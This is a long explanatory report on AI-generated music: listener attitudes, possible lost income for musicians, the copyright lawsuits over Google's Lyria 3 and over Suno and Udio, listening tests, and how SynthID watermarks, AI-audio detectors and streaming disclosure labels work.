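A few AI acts have attracted a real audience. Xania Monet and Breaking Rust, which both disclose that they use AI, have appeared on Billboard's charts. Monet is an invented singer. Telisha Jones, a poet in Mississippi, writes the words and uses Suno to make the music. Billboard reported that the act signed a record deal worth millions of dollars. Monet's success shows that some people want this music, though fans may be responding partly to Jones's writing.

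### What people say they want

The attitudes survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos covered 9,000 people in eight countries, including 6,672 who stream music. Among those who stream, 61 per cent said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down 5 percentage points from 2025, and 41 per cent wanted to filter it out, down from 45 per cent a year earlier. Both curiosity about AI music and the wish to avoid it may be fading a little, which could mean that more people don't care.

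Greater familiarity with AI hasn't made people keener on AI music. The share of respondents who used AI at least weekly rose by 13 points to 49 per cent, while the share who thought it could reduce creativity in music rose by 3 points to 67 per cent. Opinion changed most in the United States, where the share who saw AI as a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37 per cent. In Brazil, 61 per cent saw it as valuable.

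People also distinguish between ways of using AI. About 45 per cent found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54 per cent said it was unacceptable for the artist to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement. These figures give some support to the doubters, who think people care who made the music.

Deezer has a commercial stake in these results because it sells AI detection and advertises its AI labels. But the entertainment data company Luminate found a similar trend, with net interest in AI music falling from −13 to −20 per cent between May and November 2025, according to Michigan Public. Net interest is the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. About a third of people were indifferent. If exactly a third were, −20 would mean roughly 23 per cent in favour and 43 per cent against.

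The decline was especially large among young people. Luminate didn't ask why, but its analyst Audrey Schomer suggested that musicians' campaigns, fatigue with AI and worries about jobs might all contribute. People were most negative about new AI songs in the style of an existing artist. Schomer therefore expects the planned remix tools to face "a potential uphill battle".

Surveys like these measure disapproval better than demand. Someone may tell a pollster that AI music threatens artists and then happily play it. The questions also mostly concern music on streaming services, so they hardly test Google's argument about songs for friends. Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch that hides AI music from search results. The number of people who use it will be better evidence, because it will show how many feel strongly enough to change a setting.

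A controlled experiment would be better still. A streaming service could put AI songs and human songs by unknown artists into the same playlists, show labels to a random half of listeners, and count how often each group skips. If people skipped AI songs only when they saw the label, they would be objecting to where the music came from rather than how it sounds.

### What AI music replaces

AI music can't yet have taken much streaming money from musicians. If AI songs get 0.5 per cent of a service's plays and are paid for like any others, they earn $5 of every $1,000 in royalties. CISAC and PMP Strategy forecast a much larger effect, with AI putting nearly a quarter of creators' revenues at risk by 2028. Both could be right if AI music grows quickly or if most of the losses happen outside streaming.

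Private listening to Gemini's songs is probably small as well. Suppose people played each of the first 150 million songs three times, or 450 million plays in ten weeks. If Apple's two billion fraudulent plays were less than 1 per cent of its total, Apple Music had more than 200 billion plays in 2025, or over 38 billion in an average ten weeks. Gemini's songs would then have had at most about 1 per cent as many plays as Apple Music, and nearly all of them would have been short clips. In the quarter when Lyria 3 launched, Google's subscriptions for YouTube Music and YouTube Premium grew more than in any quarter since 2018. There is no sign of people giving up streaming to make songs, though this doesn't prove that making songs has no effect on streaming.

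Streaming figures leave out music that people hear as part of something else. Google Workspace suggested Lyria 3 for jingles and for instrumentals in class presentations, and later recommended the longer tracks for projects and presentations at work. YouTube creators can also use Lyria for Shorts soundtracks. According to Pichai, more than 10 million channels publish Shorts each day. Nobody outside Google knows what percentage of them use AI soundtracks, but if only 1 per cent used one a day, that would be 100,000 a day, more than the number of AI tracks Deezer receives.

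How much income musicians lose to AI music depends on what users would have done without it. In a hypothetical set of 100 videos with AI soundtracks, 60 would otherwise have had no music, 25 would have used a free track, 14 would have used a stock recording with a $20 licence, and one would have had a new piece by a composer for $1,000. AI music replaces paid work in 15 of these videos, and musicians and stock libraries lose $1,280, of which $1,000 is the one commission. A count of AI soundtracks would therefore be of little use for estimating lost income without data on who had stopped hiring composers.

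The price gives businesses a reason to switch. At Google's developer rates, 100 full-length songs from Lyria 3 Pro cost $8, less than half the price of one stock licence in the example. Some buyers will still want a composer who can discuss a scene and revise the music, or a song that audiences recognise. The most exposed musicians are probably those who make background music for buyers who mainly want something cheap that fits.

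Better evidence would come from sellers' data, such as sales at stock-music libraries and the number and price of commissions for advertisements, podcasts and small films. If AI is replacing this work, income from simple background music should fall faster than income from concerts or music for major films, which are harder to replace with a short prompt.

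## Whether Google had the right to train on the music

Google says it trained Lyria 3 on materials it "has a right to use" under its "terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable law", but it hasn't said which recordings these were. In the launch post, Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote only that Google had been "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements". A Google representative gave the "right to use" answer after a Billboard journalist pressed for more, according to MusicRadar's *A fun, unique way to express yourself*. Google repeated it when it announced Lyria 3 Pro in March but wouldn't share further details, as The Decoder's *Google launches AI music generator Lyria 3 Pro* noted. In June, Google declined to comment when journalists asked whether it trains Lyria on YouTube videos, Ferra.ru reported.

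### What the three grounds cover

YouTube's terms of service are the standard contract that people accept when they upload a video. Nobody negotiates them, and the uploader gives YouTube a licence free of charge. YouTube and Google also negotiate partner agreements, usually in private, with companies such as record labels and distributors.

"Applicable law" covers uses that need no permission. The simplest case is music whose copyright has expired. The disputed case is fair use, a US legal rule that sometimes lets people copy protected work without permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

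Google needs only one of these grounds for each recording, and it hasn't said how much of the music depends on each ground. It could make the same statement whether it had paid for nearly all the music or had paid for very little and was confident that fair use covered the rest.

*Gemini's Music Generator* nevertheless reported that Google had "licensed" the training data, and called this a significant change from Lyria 2. Google has said neither. Any music it used under fair use would have no licence. A song uploaded under YouTube's standard terms does come with a licence, but most readers would take "licensed" to mean that Google had asked the musician and paid for the use.

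### The independent musicians' lawsuit

On 6 March 2026, 16 days after Lyria 3 launched in Gemini, a group of independent musicians sued Google in federal court in Chicago. Judge Sunil Harjani is hearing the case, according to Law360's *Kogon et al v. Google, LLC* (2026).

The plaintiffs are ten musicians and a company. Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube* lists the New York singer-songwriter Sam Kogon, the composer Magnus Fiennes, the producer Michael Mell, the father-and-son duo Stan and James Burjek, four members of the Chicago band Directrix, David Woulard, and the R&B group Attack the Sound. Google is the fourth AI developer the plaintiffs have sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026). The musicians hope to represent many others in a class action, which the court would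 have to approve.

They allege that Google copied at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music. These numbers come from two papers by Google researchers, both older than Lyria 3. In the 2022 paper, the researchers described collecting about 50 million music videos from the internet, taking 30 seconds from each and keeping roughly 44 million clips, or about 367,000 hours. In the 2023 paper, they described training on 5 million clips totaling 280,000 hours, an average of nearly three and a half minutes each.

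The 280,000 hours are therefore not the length of the 44 million clips. They also can't all be music by the people who sued, because that much music would take 32 years to play. Bloomberg Law's description of the hours as "the artists' music" is wrong if "the artists" means those people.

The papers are good evidence of how Google's researchers gathered music a few years ago. The musicians say that neither paper mentions a licence or names anyone who gave permission. They also point out that Google at first held back MusicLM, a music generator it finished in 2023, partly over concerns about the misappropriation of creative work, and they argue that Google therefore knew of the legal risk. But the papers don't show what music Google used to train Lyria 3, which it released in 2026. Google may have kept the old collection, added to it or replaced it.

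The musicians make more than a dozen legal claims. The table lists five of the main ones, with the replies from Google's lawyers as summarised in Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*.

| Claim | What the musicians allege | Google's main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Google copied recordings, compositions and lyrics to train its models | YouTube's terms gave it a licence |
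| Removed metadata | Google stripped out details such as the artist's name and the title | The musicians don't identify which details it removed from which song |
| Broken access controls | Google got around technical protections on the music | The musicians gave it access by uploading their songs |
| Voiceprints | Google extracted and stored digital representations of their voices | This is speculation |
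| False endorsement | Lyria's output could make people think the musicians were involved | Their voices aren't well known enough, and they name no listener who was misled |

The voiceprint claim relies on an Illinois law that requires written consent before a company collects biometric information. Google's lawyers argue that it is hard to see how Google kept a catalogue of identifiable voices if it removed the artists' names at the start of training, as the musicians allege. They add that Magenta RealTime, a public Google model with the same architecture as Lyria, contains no voiceprints.

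That comparison may be weak for Lyria 3. The musicians describe a model that predicts pieces of music one after another, much as a language model predicts text, whereas Google's model card describes latent diffusion. If the two models work differently, little can be inferred about one from the contents of the other. Suno faces a similar claim from another group of artists, and in November a judge refused to dismiss it. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reported that The Chicks were among 16 artists who had joined the case.

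The musicians want more than money from Google. In the *Joint Initial Status Report* by Kimbarovsky, Schapiro and colleagues (2026), which lawyers for both sides filed in May, they ask for the destruction of training data that infringes their rights. Where necessary, they also want Google to delete or change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This could cost Google more than damages would, because developers have no reliable way to remove a few songs from a finished model and might have to retrain it.

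### Google's argument from YouTube's terms

On 8 June, Google (2026) asked the judge to dismiss the whole case. Its main argument has four steps:

1. The musicians accepted YouTube's terms of service.
2. Those terms license YouTube to copy uploaded music and make derivative works from it.
3. The licence extends to YouTube's affiliates, including Google.
4. Training Lyria is one of the uses that the licence allows.

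Google argues that the musicians accepted the terms, citing their complaint, in which they describe making their songs commercially available on YouTube. In May, the two sides still listed this as an open factual question. By July, Google was arguing that the musicians didn't dispute having distributed their songs under those terms, according to MLex's *Google files reply for dismissing musicians' US copyright claims over YouTube uploads* (2026).

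Acceptance could be harder to show for the wider class. A fan or a former bandmate can upload a song to YouTube, but they can't license rights that belong to someone else. According to Law360's summary, the musicians also accuse Google of taking songs from "across the internet". A contract about YouTube uploads may not cover a copy from another website.

The licence is broadly worded. The 2019 version allows YouTube to "use" what people upload, including to "reproduce, distribute, [and] prepare derivative works" (new works based on existing ones). The musicians' best objection probably concerns the purposes the licence allows. Google's lawyers quote the 2008 and 2012 versions as licensing use "in connection with" the business of YouTube and its affiliates, but how much "business" covers is unclear.

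YouTube has to copy a video to store it, convert it to other formats and play it to viewers, so one could read the licence as permission to run a video site. On the broadest reading, it covers anything Google does commercially, so Google could presumably use a musician's song in a television advertisement for its phones without paying. The musicians argued for a narrower licence, but Google replied that the plain terms don't support one.

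It is harder to dispute that the licence covers Google itself, because Google provides the YouTube service and YouTube's terms define affiliates as the other companies in the Alphabet group.

The last step is the hardest for Google because none of the wording its lawyers quoted mentions AI training. Someone who uploaded a song in 2008 could hardly have expected YouTube's owner to build an AI model that generates songs. Google answers that uploaders also agreed to accept later versions of the terms, but the later wording it quotes doesn't mention AI training either. Google also cites two earlier cases in which courts relied on YouTube's terms to dismiss claims, but neither was about training an AI model.

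The word "reproduce" helps Google, since training involves making copies. The musicians can reply that courts often interpret an unclear standard contract against the company that wrote it. A judge who finds the terms ambiguous would normally let the case continue, because a motion to dismiss is meant for claims that fail even if the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Google's argument is serious, but it can get the case dismissed only if the judge finds that the terms clearly cover a use they don't name.

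Google's lawyers accept that the licence doesn't cover the voiceprint claim, because Illinois requires a separate written release. They argue instead that federal copyright law overrides that claim.

Complete Music Update pointed out that if the licence argument succeeds, Google would not have to pay independent musicians or prove fair use to train on songs they uploaded. The argument isn't specific to music, so it would presumably apply to other kinds of YouTube video.

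### Whether Lyria learned from these musicians' songs

Google's lawyers also call the lawsuit an "unsupported hypothesis". They say the musicians' only reason for thinking that Google trained Lyria 3 on their songs is that the songs were on YouTube while Google was developing the model.

Complete Music Update objected that the musicians can only guess at Google's training data because Google keeps it secret. The lawsuit could force Google to reveal the data through discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. But in the *Joint Initial Status Report*, Google said it would ask the judge to postpone discovery until after a ruling on its motion to dismiss. The musicians said they would oppose the delay.

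Google argues both that nobody can prove it used the songs and that it had permission to use them. The two arguments are compatible, and defendants often make arguments like this. But Google's public statement makes the first one less convincing. If Google's right to the training music rests partly on its terms of service, it probably trained on at least some music that people had uploaded under those terms.

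A simple calculation shows why availability on YouTube is some evidence but may not be enough. Suppose Google had trained on one in 20 of the songs on YouTube, chosen at random. The chance that it used at least one song by a musician with 20 songs there would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The musician would probably be right to suspect Google. But a copyright claim has to be about particular works, and each song would have only a 5 per cent chance of being in the training data.

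The argument has worked for Google before. In September 2025, a California judge in another case dismissed claims about ten of its AI models because the plaintiffs hadn't connected their work to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). She let some other infringement claims go ahead.

The lawyers also argue, on the question of harm, that the musicians haven't identified any Lyria track that copies one of their songs. This weakens claims about Lyria's output, but it matters much less for the claim about training, because copying a song into a training dataset can infringe copyright even if the model never reproduces it.

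In October, another California judge took a more favourable view of creators' claims of harm, refusing to dismiss a lawsuit by YouTube creators against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, over videos it had allegedly taken to train AI. The judge found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had got around some of YouTube's technical protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. The ruling doesn't bind the court in Chicago, and ByteDance, unlike Google, can't claim that creators gave it a licence when they uploaded their videos to YouTube.

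A few of the musicians, Mell and the members of Directrix, hadn't registered the works they were suing over when the case began. US law generally requires registration before a copyright lawsuit. If the judge finds that they needed to register first, their copyright claims could fail regardless of what YouTube's terms allow.

Google filed its last known arguments on the motion in July. By early December, there was no public sign of a ruling.

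### Music under negotiated contracts

Google may have different rights to recordings from the largest record companies, because these companies negotiate their own contracts with YouTube. Complete Music Update presumed that these contracts give Google narrower rights to train AI than YouTube's standard terms do. This is plausible, since a company with thousands of famous recordings can bargain over each use, while an individual uploader can only accept the standard terms or stay off YouTube. But the contracts aren't public. Some may allow training for an extra payment, and others may forbid it or not mention it.

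The same song can also fall under more than one contract. An independent singer might use a distributor to get a song into YouTube Music and then personally upload its video to YouTube. The distributor's negotiated contract would apply to the first copy and YouTube's standard terms to the second. If the distributor's contract ruled out AI training, Google could still argue that the singer had allowed it by uploading the video.

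YouTube's Content ID system may hold a third copy. The musicians say it contains more than 50 million reference files from rights holders, including full-length recordings with the names of the artist and owner. These would be unusually well-organised training data, but there is no public evidence that Google used them for Lyria. Rights holders supply the files to help YouTube find unauthorised copies of their music. Using them to train a music generator would therefore be especially hard to defend unless the contracts allowed it.

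In their complaint, the musicians' lawyers say Google "has not named any agreement" that covers training data, according to Loevy's *Independent Musicians Sue Google Over Creation and Distribution of AI Music*. None of the three largest record companies appears to have sued Google over Lyria. They may have agreed to the training, or they may prefer to negotiate with the owner of YouTube, which paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025.

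Even when a record company has given permission, musicians may not receive what they think they are owed. In June, the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner over money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

### Suno, Udio and fair use

Google expects to use fair use as one of its defences, but has not included it in its arguments for dismissing the case. Suno relies on fair use much more, so the record companies' lawsuits against Suno are likely to test it first.

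The three largest record companies have gone separate ways since suing Suno and Udio in 2024:

| Record company | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Two lawsuits in progress | Settled in October 2025 |
| Sony | Two lawsuits in progress | No settlement by July 2026 |
| Warner | Settled, and now a partner | Settled |

Sony filed a second lawsuit in New York in July after a court refused to let it expand the first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. The defendant is probably Udio, because the record companies sued Udio in New York.

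Universal and Sony did much the same to Suno on 18 September. Their original case covered about 560 recordings. They filed a new case over 60,202 more after the judge said further works belonged in a parallel case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

The number of recordings in the second case matters because US law allows damages for each work. A court can generally award between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If all 60,202 recordings qualify, the minimum would be about $45 million and the maximum about $9 billion.

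Universal and Sony also object to Suno's v6 models, despite Warner's part in them. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train the models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). A model trained partly on licensed music can still depend on unlicensed music, which is another reason to be careful with the word "licensed".

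In its reply, Suno admitted that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and had taken training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a program for downloading videos. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026) reported that Suno pleads fair use and accuses the record companies of misusing their copyrights. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second case until it ruled on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Tech Times had expected a fair use ruling in the summer.

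A win for Suno would help Google, which could argue that its own position is stronger because YouTube's users gave it their videos, whereas Suno had to download them. If Suno loses, Google could still argue that YouTube's terms gave it a licence to use the music people uploaded. It would have more trouble defending its use of any music it took from elsewhere on the internet, where it might have neither those terms nor a partner agreement to rely on.

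The effect on Google would also depend on the court's reasoning. A court might reject Suno's defence mainly because of how the company obtained the recordings, which would do little harm to Google. But if the court found that AI songs damage the market for the recordings a model learned from, the same reasoning could apply to Lyria.

### The Munich ruling

Fair use is American law, but Google also offers Lyria in many other countries. On 31 July, the Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. The court found Suno liable over memorised works and the model's output, and held that it could also rule on training that took place entirely in the United States, according to Constantin.

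A model has memorised a song if it can reproduce the song, or a recognisable part of it, from what it learned in training. This is different from learning what slow jams have in common. Memorisation is more likely when a song appears many times in the training data, which is one reason to remove duplicates, as Google says it did for Lyria 3.

Constantin noticed that Google's filters on requests for voices and lyrics address much the same issues as the Munich ruling. They could reduce the risk of Lyria producing a copy of someone's song. But they can't remove a song the model has already memorised, so they might not be enough if a court treats the memorised song itself as an unlawful copy. GEMA or another rights holder would still have to show that Lyria had memorised its members' songs, which nobody appears to have done publicly.

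Google's argument from YouTube's terms may also be weaker in Germany. Songwriters who join GEMA generally hand over the management of their rights to it, so they may be unable to license a song to Google themselves by uploading a video. Google would then need an agreement with GEMA that covers training, or an exception in European law.

Suno disagrees with the ruling and is considering an appeal, according to *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026). If higher courts uphold the decision on training in the United States, Google couldn't avoid German copyright law by training Lyria there. It might have to license the songs, retrain the model without them or withdraw the music feature from Germany.

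## Whether listeners can tell which music is AI-made

Most people can't reliably pick out AI music by ear. The evidence is a handful of listening tests of uneven quality, none of which used Lyria 3. Listeners who want to know where a song came from therefore depend on watermarks, detection software and labels, each of which misses a different kind of recording.

### Listening tests

The best-known result comes from the survey company Ipsos, which tested 9,000 adults in eight countries for Deezer in October 2025. Participants heard two AI tracks and one human recording and had to decide which were fully AI-generated. Deezer reported that 97 per cent failed, and it has repeated the figure in its announcements since. All three clips were rock, according to TechCentral.ie, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

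O'Brien, in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, pointed out that a single mistake counted as failure. That makes the result less alarming, but it doesn't explain all of it. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, so 87.5 per cent of coin-tossers would fail. If people had the same chance $p$ of judging each track correctly, a 3 per cent pass rate would mean

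$$p^3 = 0.03, \quad p \approx 0.31$$

This is well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Either the clips misled people, perhaps because a 55-year-old recording sounds odd next to two polished new ones, or many participants answered that they didn't know. In any case, three rock clips are too few to represent AI music in general.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues ran a more informative test in *Echoes of Humanity* (2025). They paired AI songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. For each of four pairs, listeners could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI-generated, or that they couldn't tell. A fifth pair, the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song that begins "This is not a human song", checked whether people were paying attention. The researchers kept the answers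 of 308 people who recognised the Beethoven, got that pair right and knew none of the other songs.

When these listeners named one song as the AI one, they were right 60 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 53 per cent for random pairs, which is no better than guessing, and 66 per cent for pairs of similar songs, rising to 75 per cent if the songs had lyrics. But they named one song in only 57 per cent of their answers. The rest were "both", "neither" or "can't tell", none of which was correct, so only 34 per cent of all answers were correct.

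Similar songs may be easier to judge because listeners can compare the singing and production directly, without being distracted by a difference in genre. The evidence may be too limited to rely on heavily, since the study used only ten songs for the random pairs and ten matched pairs. The effect of similarity also became statistically weak (p ≈ 0.10) once the researchers allowed for some pairs being easier than others.

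People who had played an instrument for more than ten years and people who already knew about AI music both did better, and older listeners did worse. Listeners who answered correctly were more likely to mention the voice, the sound or the technical quality.

Musical training helps little when those clues are missing. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 melodies to 71 musically trained people. Some melodies were by a small AI generator, some were by a human composer, and some were the generator's output revised by that composer. Listeners chose among those three origins, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They identified 45 per cent of the human melodies and scored close to chance on the rest. Their opinion of a melody was also linked to who they thought had composed it, even when the generator had composed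 them all. The generator was trained on only 16 vocal works by one composer, so the result is weak evidence about finished songs from Suno or Google.

Two other tests support this. Chorus.fm's *AI Generated Music Is Hard for Humans to Detect* reported an average score of 46 per cent, with listeners wrong more often than right in a few genres, especially instrumental ones. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), people heard two songs and chose the one that sounded more realistic. Songs from several AI models, including Udio, rated higher than human songs. Udio songs collected by the researchers scored about 206 Elo points above Udio songs from an earlier dataset. By the standard Elo formula, listeners would choose a song from the researchers' set about 77 per cent of the time, so results depend heavily on which AI songs a test includes.

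### What SynthID adds to a recording

Google DeepMind outlined how its SynthID watermark works in audio when it announced the first Lyria model in 2023. Software converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, adds the watermark to it, and converts the result back into sound. Google hasn't published the details for music, but an older, simpler kind of watermark shows how software can read a signal that people can't hear.

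Suppose a clip's spectrogram yields $n$ numbers, $x_1$ to $x_n$, which vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The developer has a secret pattern $w_1$ to $w_n$, in which each entry is randomly +1 or −1, and adds a faint copy of it:

$$y_i = x_i + \alpha w_i$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.05, each number changes by only a twentieth of its typical size. To check a file, the software multiplies each number by the matching entry in the pattern and takes the average:

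$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i w_i$$

In music without the watermark, the positive and negative products nearly cancel out, so the score is close to 0. In watermarked music, the faint copies add up, and the score is close to 0.05. With 10,000 numbers, chance alone moves the score by about 0.01, a fifth of the watermark's effect. The software needs the pattern but not the original recording.

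If compression halves the watermark's strength, the score falls to 0.025, only two and a half times the noise. A clip four times as long would halve the noise and restore the original five-to-one ratio. Short excerpts and excerpts with someone talking over them are therefore harder to check than whole songs.

Google DeepMind said in 2023 that it had designed SynthID to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed. The company doesn't appear to have published failure rates for music, so outsiders largely have to take that claim on trust. Academic tests have generally found that other audio watermarks survive some everyday processing but that none survives every kind of distortion.

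### What Gemini's check can establish

Users can upload a song to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it. According to Yawili and Hamed Torres, Gemini then checks for Google's SynthID watermark and uses "its own reasoning" to answer. The watermark is added deliberately and is unlikely to turn up by accident, whereas Gemini's reasoning about how a song sounds or what the file is called could easily be wrong. Users therefore need to know which of the two an answer is based on.

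A negative SynthID result means much less than a positive one, because a song made with Suno, for example, would normally not carry Google's watermark. If 500 of 1,000 recordings were AI-generated and 25 of those 500 came from Google, a perfect SynthID check would find only those 25. Of the other 975 recordings, 475 would be AI-generated, so a negative result would lower the chance that a recording was AI-generated only slightly, from 50 to 48.7 per cent. A song made with Google's tools could also test negative if heavy editing had damaged its watermark.

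### How detectors work without a watermark

Detectors like Deezer's look for traces that AI models leave in their audio. An important source is the decoder that turns latents back into sound. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common decoder layer, the transposed convolution, leaves regular patterns in the sound. The layer stretches its input sequence by spreading each number over several positions, and the spread numbers overlap at fixed intervals. Software can detect the resulting patterns at high frequencies, between about 5 and 16 kHz.

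Researchers at Deezer trained a detector for AI-made music without using any AI-generated songs. They ran copies of ordinary recordings through an audio compressor with a decoder similar to those in AI music generators, so each copy differed from its original only in the traces the decoder left. The detector caught 99.79 per cent of the processed copies in the test set and flagged none of the originals. Because it relied on traces of how the sound was produced, the musical quality of an AI song would not make it harder to detect.

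This method works less well after some common changes to the audio, and a model with a different decoder may leave different traces. Deezer says its commercial tool can be trained to recognise practically any generator with examples of its music, and increasingly works on generators it hasn't been trained on. Other detectors analyse the lyrics instead, which makes them less sensitive to changes in the sound but less accurate.

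Deezer has labelled AI music for its own listeners since June 2025. A year later, Deezer (2026) launched a free tool that detects AI music in playlists from 20 streaming platforms, perhaps including ones made with Playlist Playground. Billboard also uses Deezer's software to check its charts.

### How many human recordings a detector would flag

Deezer says its detection tool misses 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. If Deezer received 90,000 of each in a day, roughly as at June's peak, the tool would miss 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag up to 9 human recordings. At that rate, it would wrongly flag up to about 3,300 human recordings a year.

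The chance that a flagged track really is AI-generated also depends on how common AI tracks are. If $\pi$ is the AI share of uploads, it is

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.998\,\pi}{0.998\,\pi + 0.0001\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies Deezer's error rates to 180,000 tracks with different AI shares.

| AI share | AI tracks caught | Human tracks wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
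|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89,820 | 9 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 17,964 | 16 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 180 | 18 | 9% |

If Deezer's own published error rates are right, a flag on a new upload is therefore very reliable. A flag is still worth checking when the recording comes from a collection with hardly any AI music, such as an archive of old albums. If the false-alarm rate were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, Deezer would wrongly flag 900 human recordings a day.

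When Deezer wrongly flags a musician's work as AI-made, it labels the music as AI and doesn't recommend it. Deezer labels albums rather than single tracks, which it says further reduces errors, but a mistake presumably affects every song on the album.

### Apple's disclosure rules

Apple first relied on labels and distributors to declare AI use. Its Transparency Tags for tracks, compositions, artwork and videos date from 4 March 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. The artwork tag covers a whole album, and the composition tag includes lyrics, according to The Decoder's *Apple puts AI disclosure responsibility on labels and distributors*. Suppliers have to use a tag when AI generated a "material portion" of the content, but Apple's public definition gives no percentage.

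The tags were optional at first. On 20 August, Apple emailed its partners that they would become mandatory and that listeners would see them as "Made With AI" labels "later this year", Mendes reported. The requirement also covers "AI platform generated" tracks, which Apple defines as anything "primarily derived from a generative AI service". Two days later, Apple's technical specification still described the tags as optional, according to Alston (2026) in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*. Apple gave no launch date for the visible labels, and by early December there was no public sign that they had appeared. YouTube Music added an AI label to its player in October, according to Li (2026) in *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen*.

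Apple's specification reads, for a missing tag, "If omitted, none is assumed." PPC Land's *Apple Music's new AI tags put the honesty burden on labels* took this to mean that Apple checks nothing and relies entirely on suppliers. That was probably too strong, since Apple also checks declarations with its detection software. It is less clear what Apple does when the software and a declaration disagree.

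Suppliers' declarations need some checking. SubmitHub, a song-promotion service for musicians, used its own detector to analyse more than a million songs released in July. Kielty (2026), in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*, reported that submitters had marked as not AI 31 per cent of the songs its detector classed as AI-generated. The detector may have been wrong about a few of those songs. Still, if the same share of Deezer's 90,000 daily AI tracks were falsely declared, declarations alone would miss about 27,900 a day, compared with 180 for Deezer's detector.

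### A human singer over a Lyria backing track

Suppose a singer writes a melody and lyrics, generates an instrumental backing track with Lyria, and records the vocals. Under Apple's rules, the backing is surely a material portion of the recording, so the distributor has to use the track tag. Whether the composition tag applies is harder to say, because Lyria may have supplied the chords and the bass line. Listeners would then see "Made With AI" on a song whose vocals, melody and lyrics all came from a person.

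In July, trade bodies including the IFPI and the RIAA announced a voluntary system with separate labels for "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" recordings. Alston reported that a recording can be labeled "AI-Assisted" only if people perform both the lead vocals and the primary instruments. The singer meets only one of these requirements, so the song would presumably be labeled "AI-Generated", as would a song made from a one-sentence prompt.

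Detectors are also unreliable in this case. Rigaud and colleagues took 150 songs, ran either the vocals or the accompaniment through the audio compressor to imitate AI output, and mixed the parts at different volumes. Their detector labelled a real voice over an artificial backing as fully AI in 97 to 100 per cent of mixes. For an artificial voice over a real backing, the figure ranged from 12 per cent when the voice was quiet to 89 per cent when it was loud. The difference is probably due to drums and other percussion, which dominate the high frequencies the detector relies on.

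When the researchers separated the voice from the backing before running the detector, it labelled the real voice artificial about 95 per cent of the time with the two at equal volume, apparently because the separation software spread the traces across both parts. They did better by estimating how loud each part was at each moment and comparing this with where the traces appeared, but they still found it hard to distinguish a real voice over an AI backing from a fully AI song. The test tracks were imitations rather than Lyria tracks, and Deezer's commercial tool may behave differently. If it makes the same mistakes, Deezer could stop recommending the singer's music under a rule meant for fully AI-generated music.

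SynthID, Google's watermarking software, might be the most accurate way to tell. Google DeepMind said in 2023 that it could scan a track to find which parts contained the watermark, so it could in principle detect Lyria-generated music under the vocals. But finding no watermark in the vocals wouldn't show that the voice was human.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act puts the main duty on companies that provide AI generators. They must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.

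An inaudible watermark like SynthID is the kind of marking the Act calls for. Interoperability may be harder for Google to achieve, since Deezer and Apple can make little use of a mark that only Google's software can read.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027. Lyria 3 came out before August, so Google's deadline for it depends on the extension's final terms.

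The Act doesn't require streaming services to show a label on every AI song. People who publish deepfakes have to disclose them, which could apply to a convincing imitation of a real singer, although the rule is lighter for evidently artistic works. The rule probably wouldn't apply to an original song by an invented singer, so a European listener could play a properly marked AI song without seeing any notice.

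### What each method catches

The methods overlap most on fully AI-generated songs and least on songs that people and AI made together. This table applies to files that have not been heavily edited.

| Recording | SynthID check | Detector | Apple's tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song from Gemini | Should find it | Likely, if the detector recognises Lyria | If the supplier declares it |
| Song from Suno | Finds nothing | Likely | If the supplier declares it |
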